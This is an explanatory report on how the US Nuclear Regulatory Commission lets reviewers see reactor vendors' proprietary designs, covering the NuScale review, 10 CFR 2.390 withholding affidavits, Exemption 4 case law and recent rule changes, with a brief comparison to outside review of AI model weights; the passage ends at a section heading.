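# Reviewer access to proprietary designs in nuclear reactor licensing, and what it implies for AI model weights

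## How a reactor design is reviewed, and by whom

No company may build or run a civilian nuclear power plant in the United States without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. A reactor vendor has to show the NRC how its design works and why it is safe. Much of the evidence is proprietary information, meaning trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the owner asks the NRC to withhold from the public. Reactor licensing therefore needs rules for who may read a company's secrets to judge the safety of its product, and on what terms. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence now face a similar question about what reviewers of their models may see, and reactor licensing offers a long-running precedent.

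### What a vendor submits

The central document is the safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant uses it to describe the design, a range of hypothetical accidents, and the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. A vendor cannot test severe accidents on a full-size reactor, so the argument rests largely on calculation. Engineers write programs, called codes, that simulate how water, steam, fuel and neutrons behave when a pipe breaks or a valve sticks, and they check the codes against experiments on smaller test rigs. They also need data on the fuel, such as its composition, how its metal cladding ages, and how much heat it can take before it fails.

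Vendors guard all of this closely. A rival that obtained the test results could check its own codes without paying for the experiments, and a fuel supplier's measurements would help a competitor bid for the same contracts. NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors assembled from factory-built modules, says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour developing the information for its first application.

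The NRC protects details of a plant's physical and cyber security as well as commercial secrets. It protects the security details without waiting for a request, but the owner of a commercial secret has to ask for protection by sending a signed affidavit under 10 CFR 2.390, as the NRC's *Protection of Sensitive Information* explains.

### One design, from first talks to decision

The review of NuScale's first design, the US600, is easy to follow because most of its steps have a public date. The plant has up to twelve modules in a large pool. Each module produces about 50 megawatts of electricity, and water moves through its core by natural circulation, without pumps.

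A company and the NRC start talking before the company applies. The company may send a voluntary letter of intent, and the NRC opens a project number and starts billing for its time. The company can then submit white papers to get the staff's reaction to a new or difficult issue, or draft sections of the application for a readiness check. The NRC's *Pre-application Process* also describes the topical report, a more formal document that a vendor submits for approval of a single critical technical issue. Once the staff approve a method or component, the vendor can cite the report in many applications without having to justify it again. A list of approved NuScale reports from the NRC (2020) includes one on "Risk Significance Determination" that dates from October 2016, before the company had submitted any application.

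Some of these reports contain central parts of the safety case. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, a page on the company's later design, lists a report on NuScale's model of loss-of-coolant accidents, in which the water that cools the core escapes. In the report numbers on such lists, P marks a proprietary report, NP marks a non-proprietary version for the public with the protected passages removed, and a final A means that the NRC has approved the report.

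NuScale filed its application on 31 December 2016. NRC staff checked that it contained enough information to review, then accepted it in March 2017 and placed it on the docket, the official record on which the NRC must base its decision. The NRC's *Application Documents for the NuScale US600 Design* lists ten parts, including Part 9, "Withheld Information". The detailed tier of the safety analysis report alone has 21 chapters, on subjects from the reactor core to the training and procedures of the people who would run it.

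In the first of six review phases, which ended in April 2018, the staff wrote a preliminary evaluation and sent NuScale requests for additional information, which are written questions that the vendor answers for the record. NuScale Power says that phase took 115,000 hours of work. The company also supplied more than 2 million pages of supporting material for regulatory audits, in which NRC staff examine documents that a vendor has not formally submitted. The application was a little over 12,000 pages. By the company's figures, the staff could consult well over a hundred pages of audit material for every page of the application, so any account of how much reviewers see has to include that material.

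The staff presented their findings on whether the design meets the safety requirements in a safety evaluation. They first produced a version with open items, then one with none, and then a final one. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* records that two chapters were still preliminary when the agency declared the second phase complete in July 2019. One of them was chapter 15, on accident analysis, where the vendor's codes matter most. The final evaluation followed on 28 August 2020.

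Between those drafts, the design went twice to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a committee of experts that Congress created to advise the Commission on reactor safety. For NuScale, individual members read each chapter of the later draft, and the committee concentrated on a few problems that cut across chapters. It does not repeat the staff's whole review. Its letter to the NRC's chairman, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), illustrates what such a review can find.

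One problem concerned boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep a reactor shut down. When water boils in the core after an accident, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses elsewhere in the vessel as water with almost no boron in it. If that water surged back into the core, it could restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed its design while the committee was still reviewing the issue. The committee remained uneasy about accidents in which the operators' recovery actions might push the diluted water into the core. The staff had decided that the plant's risk assessment did not need an update to cover such accidents, and the committee did not completely agree.

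Other concerns were about test results. NuScale had already modified its emergency cooling valves after testing them, and the committee asked to review the further tests that would qualify them for long service. It also thought the steam generators had not yet been sufficiently validated, and some members held that NuScale should have finished that work before receiving any approval. The committee nevertheless recommended certification, provided that three unresolved parts of the design stayed open for later review. To reach these judgements, reviewers needed the vendor's calculations and test data, not just a summary of the design, and the time and knowledge to question them.

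The review ended in two decisions, a standard design approval and a certification. In September 2020 the NRC staff gave NuScale the approval, which does not bind the Commission to certify or license anything. Certification took longer because the Commission grants it by making a federal regulation, with a period for public comment. According to the American Public Power Association, the NRC certified the US600 in 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied. The US460, a 77-megawatt version of the module, moved faster. The NRC (2025) approved it in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application.

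### What each approval allows

A design certification settles the safety of a standard design for 15 years, apart from any particular site, but does not permit anyone to build a reactor. A company that later wants to build the design can refer to the certification, and the NRC does not review the resolved issues again. The NRC can change a certified design only if it finds that the design did not comply with the rules in force when it was certified, or if adequate protection of the public requires a change. The certified design also becomes an appendix to the NRC's published regulations, even though part of the evidence for it is not public.

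A construction permit lets its holder build a plant at a named site, but not run it. The applicant needs only a preliminary safety analysis report and can keep changing the design during construction. To load fuel and produce power, the company needs an operating licence, and must submit the final design to get one. Nearly all the plants now running got their licences through this two-step route, under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor, is using it today. It applied in March 2024 to build a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025. The NRC (2026) announced on 4 March that the Commission had authorised the permit, the first for a commercial reactor in nearly ten years. TerraPower must still apply for an operating licence.

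Part 52, which dates from 1989, offers a combined licence instead. The applicant supplies all the information at the start and receives one licence to build the plant and to operate it once inspections and tests confirm that it matches the licence. Part 52 also provides for design certifications and for early site permits, which approve a location before anyone has chosen a reactor for it. A third route, Part 53, is meant for newer kinds of reactor and is now in the online text of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*). According to an investors' newsletter, the NRC had received no applications under Part 53 by November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*).

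### Who reads the documents

The same report on a fuel test or an accident code has several audiences, and they do not see the same thing.

| Audience | Part in the review | How much they see |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff | Review the application and write the safety evaluation | They read the full proprietary version and, in audits, supporting files that the vendor has not submitted. |
| Contractors to the NRC | Check calculations and advise the staff, often from national laboratories | They see the protected material that their task requires, after agreeing to keep it confidential. |
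| ACRS members | Advise the Commission independently of the staff | They can read the proprietary version and discuss it in a closed session, the part of a meeting that excludes the public. |
| Hearing judges | Decide disputes about an application | They see what the parties and the staff put before them, withheld passages included. |
| Opponents in a hearing | Challenge the application | They start from the public version and may ask for more, which they read under a protective order, a binding promise of confidentiality. |
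| The public | Comments on proposed rules and attends open meetings | It receives the non-proprietary version, with the protected passages blanked out. |

The judges usually sit as an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board of one lawyer and two technical experts. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even if nobody objects. The NRC holds a hearing on an operating licence only if someone whose interests the plant might affect requests one and qualifies.

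### Two Acts and an executive order

Two general laws on open government affect what the last row of that table contains. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 requires federal agencies to release their records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, so material that a vendor claims is proprietary can stay secret even if a journalist or a competitor requests it. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can sue.

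The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that advise federal agencies from outside the regular staff. They must announce their meetings, hold them in public and make their papers available, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. The ACRS meets under this Act, and its reports "become a part of the public record", according to the NRC's *Procedures for Meetings* (2019).

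These rules are changing. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", which directed the agency to speed up licensing and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Gayed gives the deadline as 18 months, which ended in November 2026. The order also directed the NRC to cut the functions of the ACRS to the minimum that the law requires.

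By early December 2026 that work was partly done. The first major change to the reactor regulations came in October, in a final rule that lets applicants use test data and analyses from reactor demonstrations run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026, based on an NRC release). Applicants must still identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety. By early July the agency had already proposed a much larger set of changes, which ran to 553 pages by Patel's count (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In February it had planned to publish a final rule on reactor licensing and oversight on 23 November (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). The NuScale and TerraPower decisions all came before the 553-page proposal.

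Two other changes affect secrecy and review. The NRC revised Section 2.390 in a final rule issued without public comment, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) notes. A second rule, published on 17 November 2026, would narrow the work of the ACRS. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

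### Model weights

An AI model such as the ones behind commercial chatbots consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training the model on data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Many leading developers therefore keep their weights secret, for commercial and security reasons.

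An outside reviewer, someone who assesses a product's safety without working for its developer, can learn a lot by questioning a model. But answering some questions about why the model behaves as it does, or how it would behave after modification, requires access to the weights or to tools that work on them. Giving that access carries a more serious version of the risk a reactor vendor takes when it shares a proprietary design. Someone who steals the weights needs only computers to run the model, whereas a competitor that steals a fuel report still has to design, license and build a reactor.

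## What counts as proprietary information and how a vendor claims protection

Information in a reactor application becomes proprietary when its owner claims protection for it and the NRC agrees. Section 2.390 of the NRC's rules (10 CFR 2.390) makes the agency's final records public, with nine kinds of exception. The exception that matters most to a reactor vendor repeats the wording of Exemption 4, and paragraph (b) sets out the procedure for claiming it. eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* gives the version of the rule in force on 16 July 2026. The NRC published amendments to the rule in August 2026.

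### Making the claim

A company has to ask for withholding when it submits the document. The NRC has no duty to search unmarked documents for secrets and may put them on its website, so a vendor that fails to mark a document can lose protection for it.

The company must put a visible notice, such as "proprietary" or "withhold from public disclosure under 10 CFR 2.390", on the first page and on every later page with protected material. It states the ground for its claim, such as "trade secret", beside each protected passage. If it claims protection for a whole page, it can state the ground with the notice at the top.

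With the document comes the withholding affidavit, the signed statement in which the owner explains why the NRC should withhold the information and what harm disclosure would do. Under the July text the affidavit must:

- identify the document, or the part of it, that the owner wants withheld;
- give the signatory's official position;
- state the legal basis for withholding;
- include a "specific statement of the harm" that would follow from disclosure;
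- show where in the document each protected passage is.

A vendor claiming commercial secrecy must also give a full statement of reasons that addresses "with specificity" the considerations the NRC will apply. The NRC can waive the affidavit, but a vendor cannot rely on a waiver.

A vendor's claim is stronger if it identifies who would use the information, how, and what they would save. For example, the vendor could explain that a competitor could use the measured temperatures to check its own accident code without building a test rig. Writing only "disclosure would damage our business" does not identify a specific harm.

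An officer or senior manager must sign the affidavit, and the company must have specifically assigned that person to review the information and authorised them to apply for its withholding. The engineer who wrote the report therefore does not normally sign. The affidavit must come from the owner of the information, even when another company submits the document. For example, an electricity company that wants to load a new type of fuel may send the NRC a report belonging to the fuel's manufacturer, and the manufacturer must then supply the affidavit. These requirements make a named senior person answerable for the claim. If the affidavit itself contains secrets, the signatory must mark them in the same way.

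The company must also put the protected information in a separate document as far as possible. Public and secret material are often hard to separate in a technical report, where a single sentence may contain both a well-known method and a secret number, so vendors usually file proprietary and non-proprietary versions of the same report.

### How an affidavit justifies one bracketed passage

Westinghouse, an American reactor and fuel vendor, has long used a standard affidavit that ties each deletion to a reason. The company puts square brackets around a protected passage, followed by superscript letters that refer to reasons in the affidavit. The letter *a* marks passages that reveal distinguishing features of a process, component or method that competitors may not use without a licence. The letter *b* marks supporting data, such as test results, that give the company a commercial advantage.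 The letter *c* marks information that would let a competitor spend less, or do better, in designing, making or licensing a similar product. Other letters cover prices and commercial strategy, development plans, and ideas the company may want to patent. NuScale uses double braces and a similar list of reasons.

Suppose a fuel report gives the highest temperature the metal cladding reached in a test, in brackets followed by *a* and *c*. The public copy omits the number but keeps the brackets and letters. A reader can tell that the company measured a temperature in the test and is withholding the figure because it would reveal a method and save a rival money. Westinghouse gives the rest of its justification in the body of the affidavit, stating that it keeps such information in confidence under an internal system, that it sent the report to the NRC in confidence, that to the best of its knowledge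 the information is not public, and that developing the information took considerable money and skilled work.

The letters let an NRC reviewer test the claim for each bracketed passage separately, which a single claim over the whole report would not allow. But the reasons they stand for are very general and hardly vary from report to report. A reviewer cannot tell from the letter *c* why the peak temperature needs protection when the heating rate on the next line does not. The NRC judges how much detail meets the specificity requirement.

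### The NRC's decision

The NRC has to decide whether the information is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. If it is, the rule gives the NRC discretion over whether to withhold it, which involves weighing the owner's concern against the public's right to know the basis for the agency's actions. The NRC returns documents it considers irrelevant or unnecessary to its work.

When the NRC grants a request, it notifies the vendor. The public then cannot see the material, but the vendor does not control who in the licensing process reads it. By submitting a document, a vendor authorises the NRC to make as many copies as its official work requires. The agency can also require the vendor to let contractors, officials from other agencies and parties to a hearing inspect the material under a promise of confidentiality.

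When the NRC refuses to protect a document, it does not return it. It sends the company its reasons and the date on which it will publish the document. That date must be a reasonable time after the decision, which gives the company a chance to go to court. Businesses have been able to challenge a federal agency's decision to release their information since the Supreme Court's decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

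A company can ask for a document back if it withdraws it from consideration, and the NRC will normally agree. The eCFR text lists five exceptions. The NRC keeps a document that:

- forms part of the basis of an official decision;
- someone made available to an NRC advisory committee or prepared for one;
- came up in an open Commission meeting, where someone revealed it or relied on it;
- is the subject of a Freedom of Information Act request;
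- came to the agency through an investigation by its own investigators.

A vendor therefore cannot take back a report once it has reached the ACRS or a journalist has requested it. The rule also doesn't provide for advance rulings, so the vendor has to submit the information before learning whether the NRC accepts it as proprietary.

### Four considerations and some hard cases

In deciding whether information is confidential, the NRC considers:

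1. whether the owner has held it in confidence;
2. whether the owner customarily holds that type of information in confidence and, unless the company submitted it voluntarily, whether there is a rational basis for doing so;
3. whether the company sent it, and the NRC received it, in confidence;
4. whether it is available in public sources.

The rule does not rank these considerations. Until November 2025 the NRC also had to consider whether disclosure was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. The deleted passage, quoted by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, required the agency to take into account the value of the information, the effort or money spent on it, and how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it. Removing this consideration makes some claims easier to win.

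**Published equations, secret coefficients.** Take a code that calculates how quickly heat passes from a fuel rod into the surrounding water. One common textbook formula is

Nu = C × Re^m × Pr^n

Nu measures heat transfer, Re describes the flow, and Pr is a property of the water. Any engineer in the field can look the formula up, so a vendor cannot claim it as proprietary. The values of C, m and n depend partly on the shape of the fuel assembly, and the vendor may have found them by running water past electrically heated rods in its own test rig. If the vendor has never published these values, they can satisfy all four considerations. The rational basis for keeping them confidential is that they would give a rival the results of a test programme it would otherwise have to pay for. The vendor should therefore bracket the numbers and leave the formula visible.

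That may not be enough to keep the numbers secret. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln Nu = ln C + m ln Re + n ln Pr

which is a linear equation with three unknowns. Three sufficiently different test points determine them, apart from the scatter in the measurements. If the public copy includes a graph or table from which a reader can take those points, a competitor can work out the coefficients that the vendor removed from the text. To protect three numbers a vendor may need to withhold several pages of results, and the public loses information that it could have used to judge how well the formula fits.

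The rule does not define "available in public sources", and it is unclear whether the phrase covers unpublished facts that can be worked out from published ones. If a core's heat output and its number of fuel assemblies are both public, anyone can divide one by the other, so a claim to the average output per assembly should fail. But a specialist might spend months estimating the flow through a core from published drawings and pressures, and still be 10 per cent out. The vendor's exact figure would remove that uncertainty, so it has a value that the public material lacks.

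The competitive-harm consideration explicitly required the NRC to look at how hard the information was to duplicate. The agency now has to address that question under the public-availability or rational-basis consideration. One workable reading would treat a result as public if ordinary methods produce it from published figures, and as confidential if producing it takes substantial expert work, but the text does not define the line between the two.

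Suppose a safety valve sticks in one test out of twenty. The vendor keeps all its test results confidential, has shared this one only with the NRC, in confidence, and no public source mentions it. The only doubt is whether the vendor has a rational basis for keeping the result confidential. It could argue that the failure would show a rival which valve design to avoid, and that is a genuine commercial reason. But its real worry may be how customers and newspapers will react.

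Under the old consideration, the NRC had a good reason to reject such a claim. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. explained that competitive harm meant harm from competitors' use of the information, not from bad publicity. A vendor that feared only embarrassment would have struggled to meet that standard, but today it can rely on its consistent practice of secrecy and a plausible commercial reason. The NRC then has to consider the public's interest in knowing about a faulty safety valve at the balancing stage.

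Even when a vendor's claim succeeds, the public can find out that a problem exists. For example, anyone could learn from the ACRS's letter that NuScale had modified its emergency cooling valves, without seeing the test data.

### What "confidential" means in the courts

The competitive-harm consideration came from court decisions about Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption protects "confidential" commercial information, but the Act does not define the word, and judges have changed its meaning twice.

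In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted financial records that national park concession companies had given to the Department of the Interior. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that such information was confidential if disclosing it was likely to impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Courts elsewhere adopted the test.

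The part about the government's future supply of information was little help to a reactor vendor, because the NRC can refuse to approve a design if the vendor does not provide the evidence. The vendor had to show that disclosure would benefit its competitors. The NRC's own consideration used nearly the same words as the court, and it gives vendors a reason to record what their research cost. NuScale's figures for the cost of its first application are evidence of this kind.

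The second case came from the nuclear industry. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to collect reports of equipment failures and mistakes and share the lessons among plants. The institute voluntarily gave some of its reports to the NRC, on condition that the agency not release them without the institute's consent. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute argued that plant staff would be less candid if their accounts became public.

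In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full appeals court kept the *National Parks* test for information that the government requires, but adopted an easier test for information provided voluntarily. Voluntarily provided information was confidential if the provider would not customarily release that kind of information to the public. The institute's reports met this easier test, even though the NRC had the power to demand them. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, objecting that the new test left judges no independent check on whether the provider's custom was reasonable.

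The easier test helped vendors only modestly. A vendor chooses whether to apply for a design approval, but NRC regulations determine what the application must contain, and courts have generally treated such information as required. The test helped mainly with material that nobody had demanded, such as a white paper sent before applying. Section 2.390 still reflects the distinction, since the NRC looks for a rational basis for secrecy only when the submission was not voluntary.

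The Supreme Court removed the need to show competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the federal food-stamp programme. A trial court found that disclosure would not cause the shops substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It found nothing in the Freedom of Information Act about competitive harm and gave the word "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the owner always needs that assurance.

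In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that the government should still have to show genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he warned, a company could keep information from the public merely by treating it as private.

For reactor vendors this was the most important of the three decisions. A company now mainly had to show that it had kept information such as a fuel measurement secret, and no longer had to persuade a court that a competitor would profit from it. Harm still matters, however, because Congress amended the Act in 2016 so that an agency may withhold most kinds of exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York applied that requirement to Exemption 4 and looked for foreseeable harm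 to the submitter's commercial or financial interests. If a requester sues the NRC over a vendor's test data, the agency may therefore still need an explanation of how disclosure would harm the vendor.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

*Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), an NRC final rule that took effect on 26 November 2025, deleted the competitive-harm consideration because the Supreme Court had rejected the test six years earlier and the Act did not contain it. The NRC said the change would save applicants a small amount of labour, which it did not try to quantify, and found no disadvantage in dropping the information. Companies could still supply it if they wished.

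The deletion left the rule somewhat inconsistent. Morgan Lewis pointed out that an affidavit still had to contain a specific statement of harm, and that the NRC still weighed the owner's "competitive position" in the balancing step. The firm suggested that companies might want to keep explaining competitive harm, particularly when it was not obvious or was easy to explain.

The NRC (2026) addressed both points in a direct final rule published on 11 August 2026, which amends Parts 2, 7 and 10 of its regulations. A direct final rule takes effect without a further decision unless the agency receives serious objections. This one makes the following changes to withholding:

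- It deletes the statement of harm from the affidavit. The signatory would still identify the document, state their position, give the legal basis and show where the protected passages are.
- In the statement of the Commission's policy, it replaces "competitive positions" with "the identified information".
- In the balancing step, it replaces "a competitive position" with "the identified information".

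The rule keeps the four considerations, the requirement for a full statement of reasons that addresses them specifically, and the requirement that the same senior official sign. It also leaves the marking requirements and the consequences of a refusal unchanged. The rest of the rule concerns comment periods, advisory committees and security clearances.

The NRC calls the changes administrative and says they preserve its balance between secrecy and openness. As in November, it argues that the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test. That is a good reason to remove competitive harm from the definition of "confidential", the term the Court was interpreting. It is a weaker reason to remove the statement of harm, because the NRC also uses that statement to decide whether to withhold information that already meets the definition. Under the new wording, the agency would still weigh the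 "demonstrated concern for protection of the identified information", but an owner that describes no harm demonstrates little beyond its wish to keep the information private. Owners might still explain some of the harm when they give the rational basis for secrecy, which the affidavit must still address.

The rule was due to take effect on 26 October 2026, but the NRC had to withdraw it if a significant adverse comment arrived by 10 September. The NRC defines that as a comment explaining why the rule would be inappropriate, why its premise is wrong, or why it would not work without a change. If the rule was withdrawn, the NRC would treat a companion proposal published the same day as the basis for a later final rule. It would answer the comments in that final rule, and would not invite a second round unless it changed the proposal significantly. The NRC had previously withdrawn only part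 of a different direct final rule, whose effective date it confirmed in *The Sunset Rule* (2026).

It is unconfirmed whether the August rule took effect on schedule. If it did, a vendor applying in December 2026 can leave out the statement of harm. If the NRC withdrew the changes to withholding, the July text still applies and the statement is required. A vendor can avoid the problem by including the statement, since neither version forbids it and the NRC may need it in a lawsuit.

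### Other kinds of restricted information

A reactor application may also contain information that the government restricts for security reasons. The restrictions differ in the harm they are meant to prevent and in who may lift them.

| Kind of information | Harm it could cause | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information | Competitors benefit from work that the owner paid for. | The owner can show it to anyone. NRC staff use it for their work, and the agency can admit others under a promise of confidentiality. |
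| Classified information | Disclosure damages national defence or foreign relations, or helps someone make nuclear weapons. | People with a suitable security clearance who need it for their work. |
| Safeguards information | Someone uses details of guards, barriers or alarms to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. | People who need it for their work and whom the responsible organisation has judged trustworthy, normally after a background check with fingerprints. |
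| Export-controlled information | A foreign government or company acquires sensitive nuclear technology. | Generally, people in the United States who are not foreign nationals. Others need an authorisation that covers them. |

A vendor can give up its claim to proprietary information at any time, for example by publishing the results of a fuel test at a conference, but it cannot lift the restrictions on classified information, even if its own engineers produced it. To see safeguards information, a reader must have passed the necessary checks and need the information, so a promise of confidentiality is not enough.

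The NRC's rule separates commercial from security information less clearly than the table does. Under the eCFR text, the agency treats correspondence about a plant's physical protection as commercial or financial information if it is neither classified nor safeguards information. It treats information submitted in confidence by a foreign source the same way. This label determines the disclosure procedure, even though the harm from a leaked security plan is not competitive.

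Export controls can also apply to proprietary documents. The Department of Energy's Part 810 regulations control the transfer of much nuclear technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and can apply even when the transfer takes place in the United States. A foreign expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement for a vendor's fuel report may still need an export authorisation before reading it.

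## How the NRC weighs trade secrets against the public's right to know

After the NRC accepts that a passage is a trade secret or confidential, it must still decide whether to withhold it. Under Section 2.390(b)(5), in the July 2026 text from eCFR, the Commission weighs the public's right to know why the agency is acting and with what effect against the vendor's "demonstrated concern" for its competitive position. Paragraph (b)(2) notifies vendors of this policy and leaves withholding to the Commission's discretion. The NRC amendment of August 2026, if it took effect, replaces the words about competitive position but keeps the balancing test.

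The NRC can therefore refuse to protect a fuel measurement even if the vendor proves it is a trade secret. Vendors have fought this power since the 1970s. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1977, but the NRC says it has hardly ever used the power.

### What counts on each side

When the NRC weighs disclosure against a vendor's trade secrets, it counts only the public's interest in learning why the government acted and with what effect. The NRC's *Availability of Official Records* (2003), a final rule that answered vendors' objections, adopted this limit from *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1999), in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled out incidental benefits of disclosure. Suppose a vendor's heat-transfer data would help a university team design a better fuel and might also show whether the NRC was right to accept the vendor's accident code. The NRC would count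 only the second benefit in favor of disclosure.

On the other side, the vendor must have "demonstrated" its concern, so the NRC relies on the withholding affidavit to learn who could use the information and how. The rule gives no method for comparing a rival's savings with a citizen's ability to check a safety finding. Judge Posner (1984), in *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that the rule does not explicitly commit the NRC to withholding a document when the vendor has the stronger case, though he thought it might imply that commitment.

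The NRC usually favors protecting trade secrets over the public's right to know, although the wording of its test suggests that the two carry equal weight. In 2003 it described its practice as protecting proprietary material "absent extraordinary circumstances".

The balance between trade secrets and the public's right to know matters only for information that Exemption 4 covers, because the NRC must release a requested record if no exemption covers it.

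### The 1976 rule

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975. Its first rule on the subject, made in 1956, opened its official records to the public but let it withhold a document if the public interest did not require disclosure and disclosure would harm someone involved. In 1972 the commission adopted the language about balancing competitive positions against the public's right to know.

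A year later it asked for comments on five options, which are listed in Judge Gibbons's opinion in *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977). It could keep the 1972 rule, add criteria for deciding what was proprietary, bar proprietary information from licence applications, protect it for a limited time only, or protect only information whose release would demonstrably harm its owner's competitive position. Barring proprietary information would have made every application public in full. The NRC chose to add criteria, and published the new rule in March 1976 as Section 2.790, since renumbered Section 2.390. The wording of today's balance comes from that version.

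The 1976 rule treated licensing and rulemaking differently. In a licensing case, a vendor that failed to get protection had at least 30 days to take its document back before the NRC published it. In a rulemaking, the NRC had decided in advance that the public's interest always prevailed for information that became the basis of the final rule, so the vendor could not take that information back and the NRC would not withhold it.

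Automatic release could have caused serious trouble for reactor vendors later, because the NRC certifies a standard design by making a regulation. When it created design certification in 1989, the NRC avoided the problem by giving applicants' proprietary information the same protection as in a licensing case. Section 2.390 no longer provides for automatic release either, and its July 2026 text applies the same balancing test to licensing and rulemaking.

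### Westinghouse's challenge

Westinghouse asked the federal appeals court in Philadelphia to strike down the 1976 rule. Its main argument rested on section 103(b)(3) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires a company that wants a licence to agree to give the Commission the technical information it needs to protect public health and safety and promote the common defence. The Commission may use the information only for those purposes. Westinghouse argued that this restricted the information to use inside the agency, and that Congress had therefore forbidden publication.

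The Act's history gave the company some support. The earlier Act of 1946 had favoured sharing licensees' information so that as many companies as possible could enter the industry. Congress dropped that aim in 1954 and, after industry witnesses asked for more protection, added the limit on use. Congressman W. Sterling Cole, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, said the Commission was not to pass the information to outsiders, because a developer had a commercial right in its new ideas.

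Gibbons agreed that Congress had turned against disclosure in 1954, but he did not agree that Congress had banned it. The Act provides for public participation in licensing and for review by the courts, and both work better if people can see the basis of a decision. Publishing a secret can therefore be a way of using it to protect health and safety. Gibbons also gave weight to the 1956 rule. The Atomic Energy Commission had written it only a year and a half after Congress passed the Act, and the rule had apparently allowed some disclosure of proprietary information ever since.

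This reasoning limits the NRC as well as the vendor. In a licensing case, the agency may publish proprietary information only if it bears on defence, health or safety. Test results for an emergency valve could qualify, but the valve's price probably would not.

The court also rejected Westinghouse's constitutional arguments. The company claimed that publication would take its property without compensation. Gibbons replied that a company acts voluntarily when it hands over information to gain the economic advantages of a licence. Westinghouse also argued that it had a right to take part in rulemakings without putting its secrets at risk. The court held that the right to be heard does not extend to being heard in secret, because other participants could not then challenge the evidence.

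The court was reassured that a vendor facing disclosure could first withdraw its document or sue. The NRC's exceptions have since greatly weakened the right to withdraw, so a vendor that fails to persuade the agency to keep its document confidential now has to rely mainly on the courts.

### The Trade Secrets Act and *Chrysler*

Westinghouse had also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and many other kinds of business information without legal authority. Offenders can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. The Philadelphia court found that the NRC's own rule gave its officials the authority they needed, since a valid regulation has the force of law.

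Two years later the Supreme Court made that argument harder in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, which had defence contracts, wanted to stop the government releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities. The Court decided three points that matter for reactor vendors:

- The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act permit agencies to withhold records but do not compel them to.
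- A company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but it can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release information in breach of that Act.
- A regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make such a regulation and the agency followed the proper procedure.

The regulations the government relied on in Chrysler's case failed the last of these requirements, but the NRC argued in 2003 that its own rule meets it. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Commission make the rules it needs to carry out the Act, one purpose of which is to spread unclassified scientific and technical information. The Commission had also adopted the balance through the required rulemaking procedure. This is a sound defence of the 1976 rule, and the Westinghouse decision supports it.

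The August 2026 amendment may be easier to challenge because it changes the wording of the balancing test, yet the NRC describes the change as administrative. A vendor could argue that only a substantive rule can authorise disclosure. The NRC could reply that it invited comments on the amendment and that it has had the power to disclose since 1976.

Judges have disagreed about how much the Trade Secrets Act covers. Posner thought that Congress had almost certainly meant it for a narrow class of secrets, such as formulas, whose loss could devastate their owner. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does. If that is right, the Supreme Court's broad reading of "confidential" in *Argus Leader* also expanded the information that officials may not release without separate authority. Whether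 the NRC can publish such information then depends heavily on the balancing test in Section 2.390.

Before releasing anything, the NRC must tell the company and let it object. Executive Order 12600 requires this of federal agencies generally.

### The Reed Report

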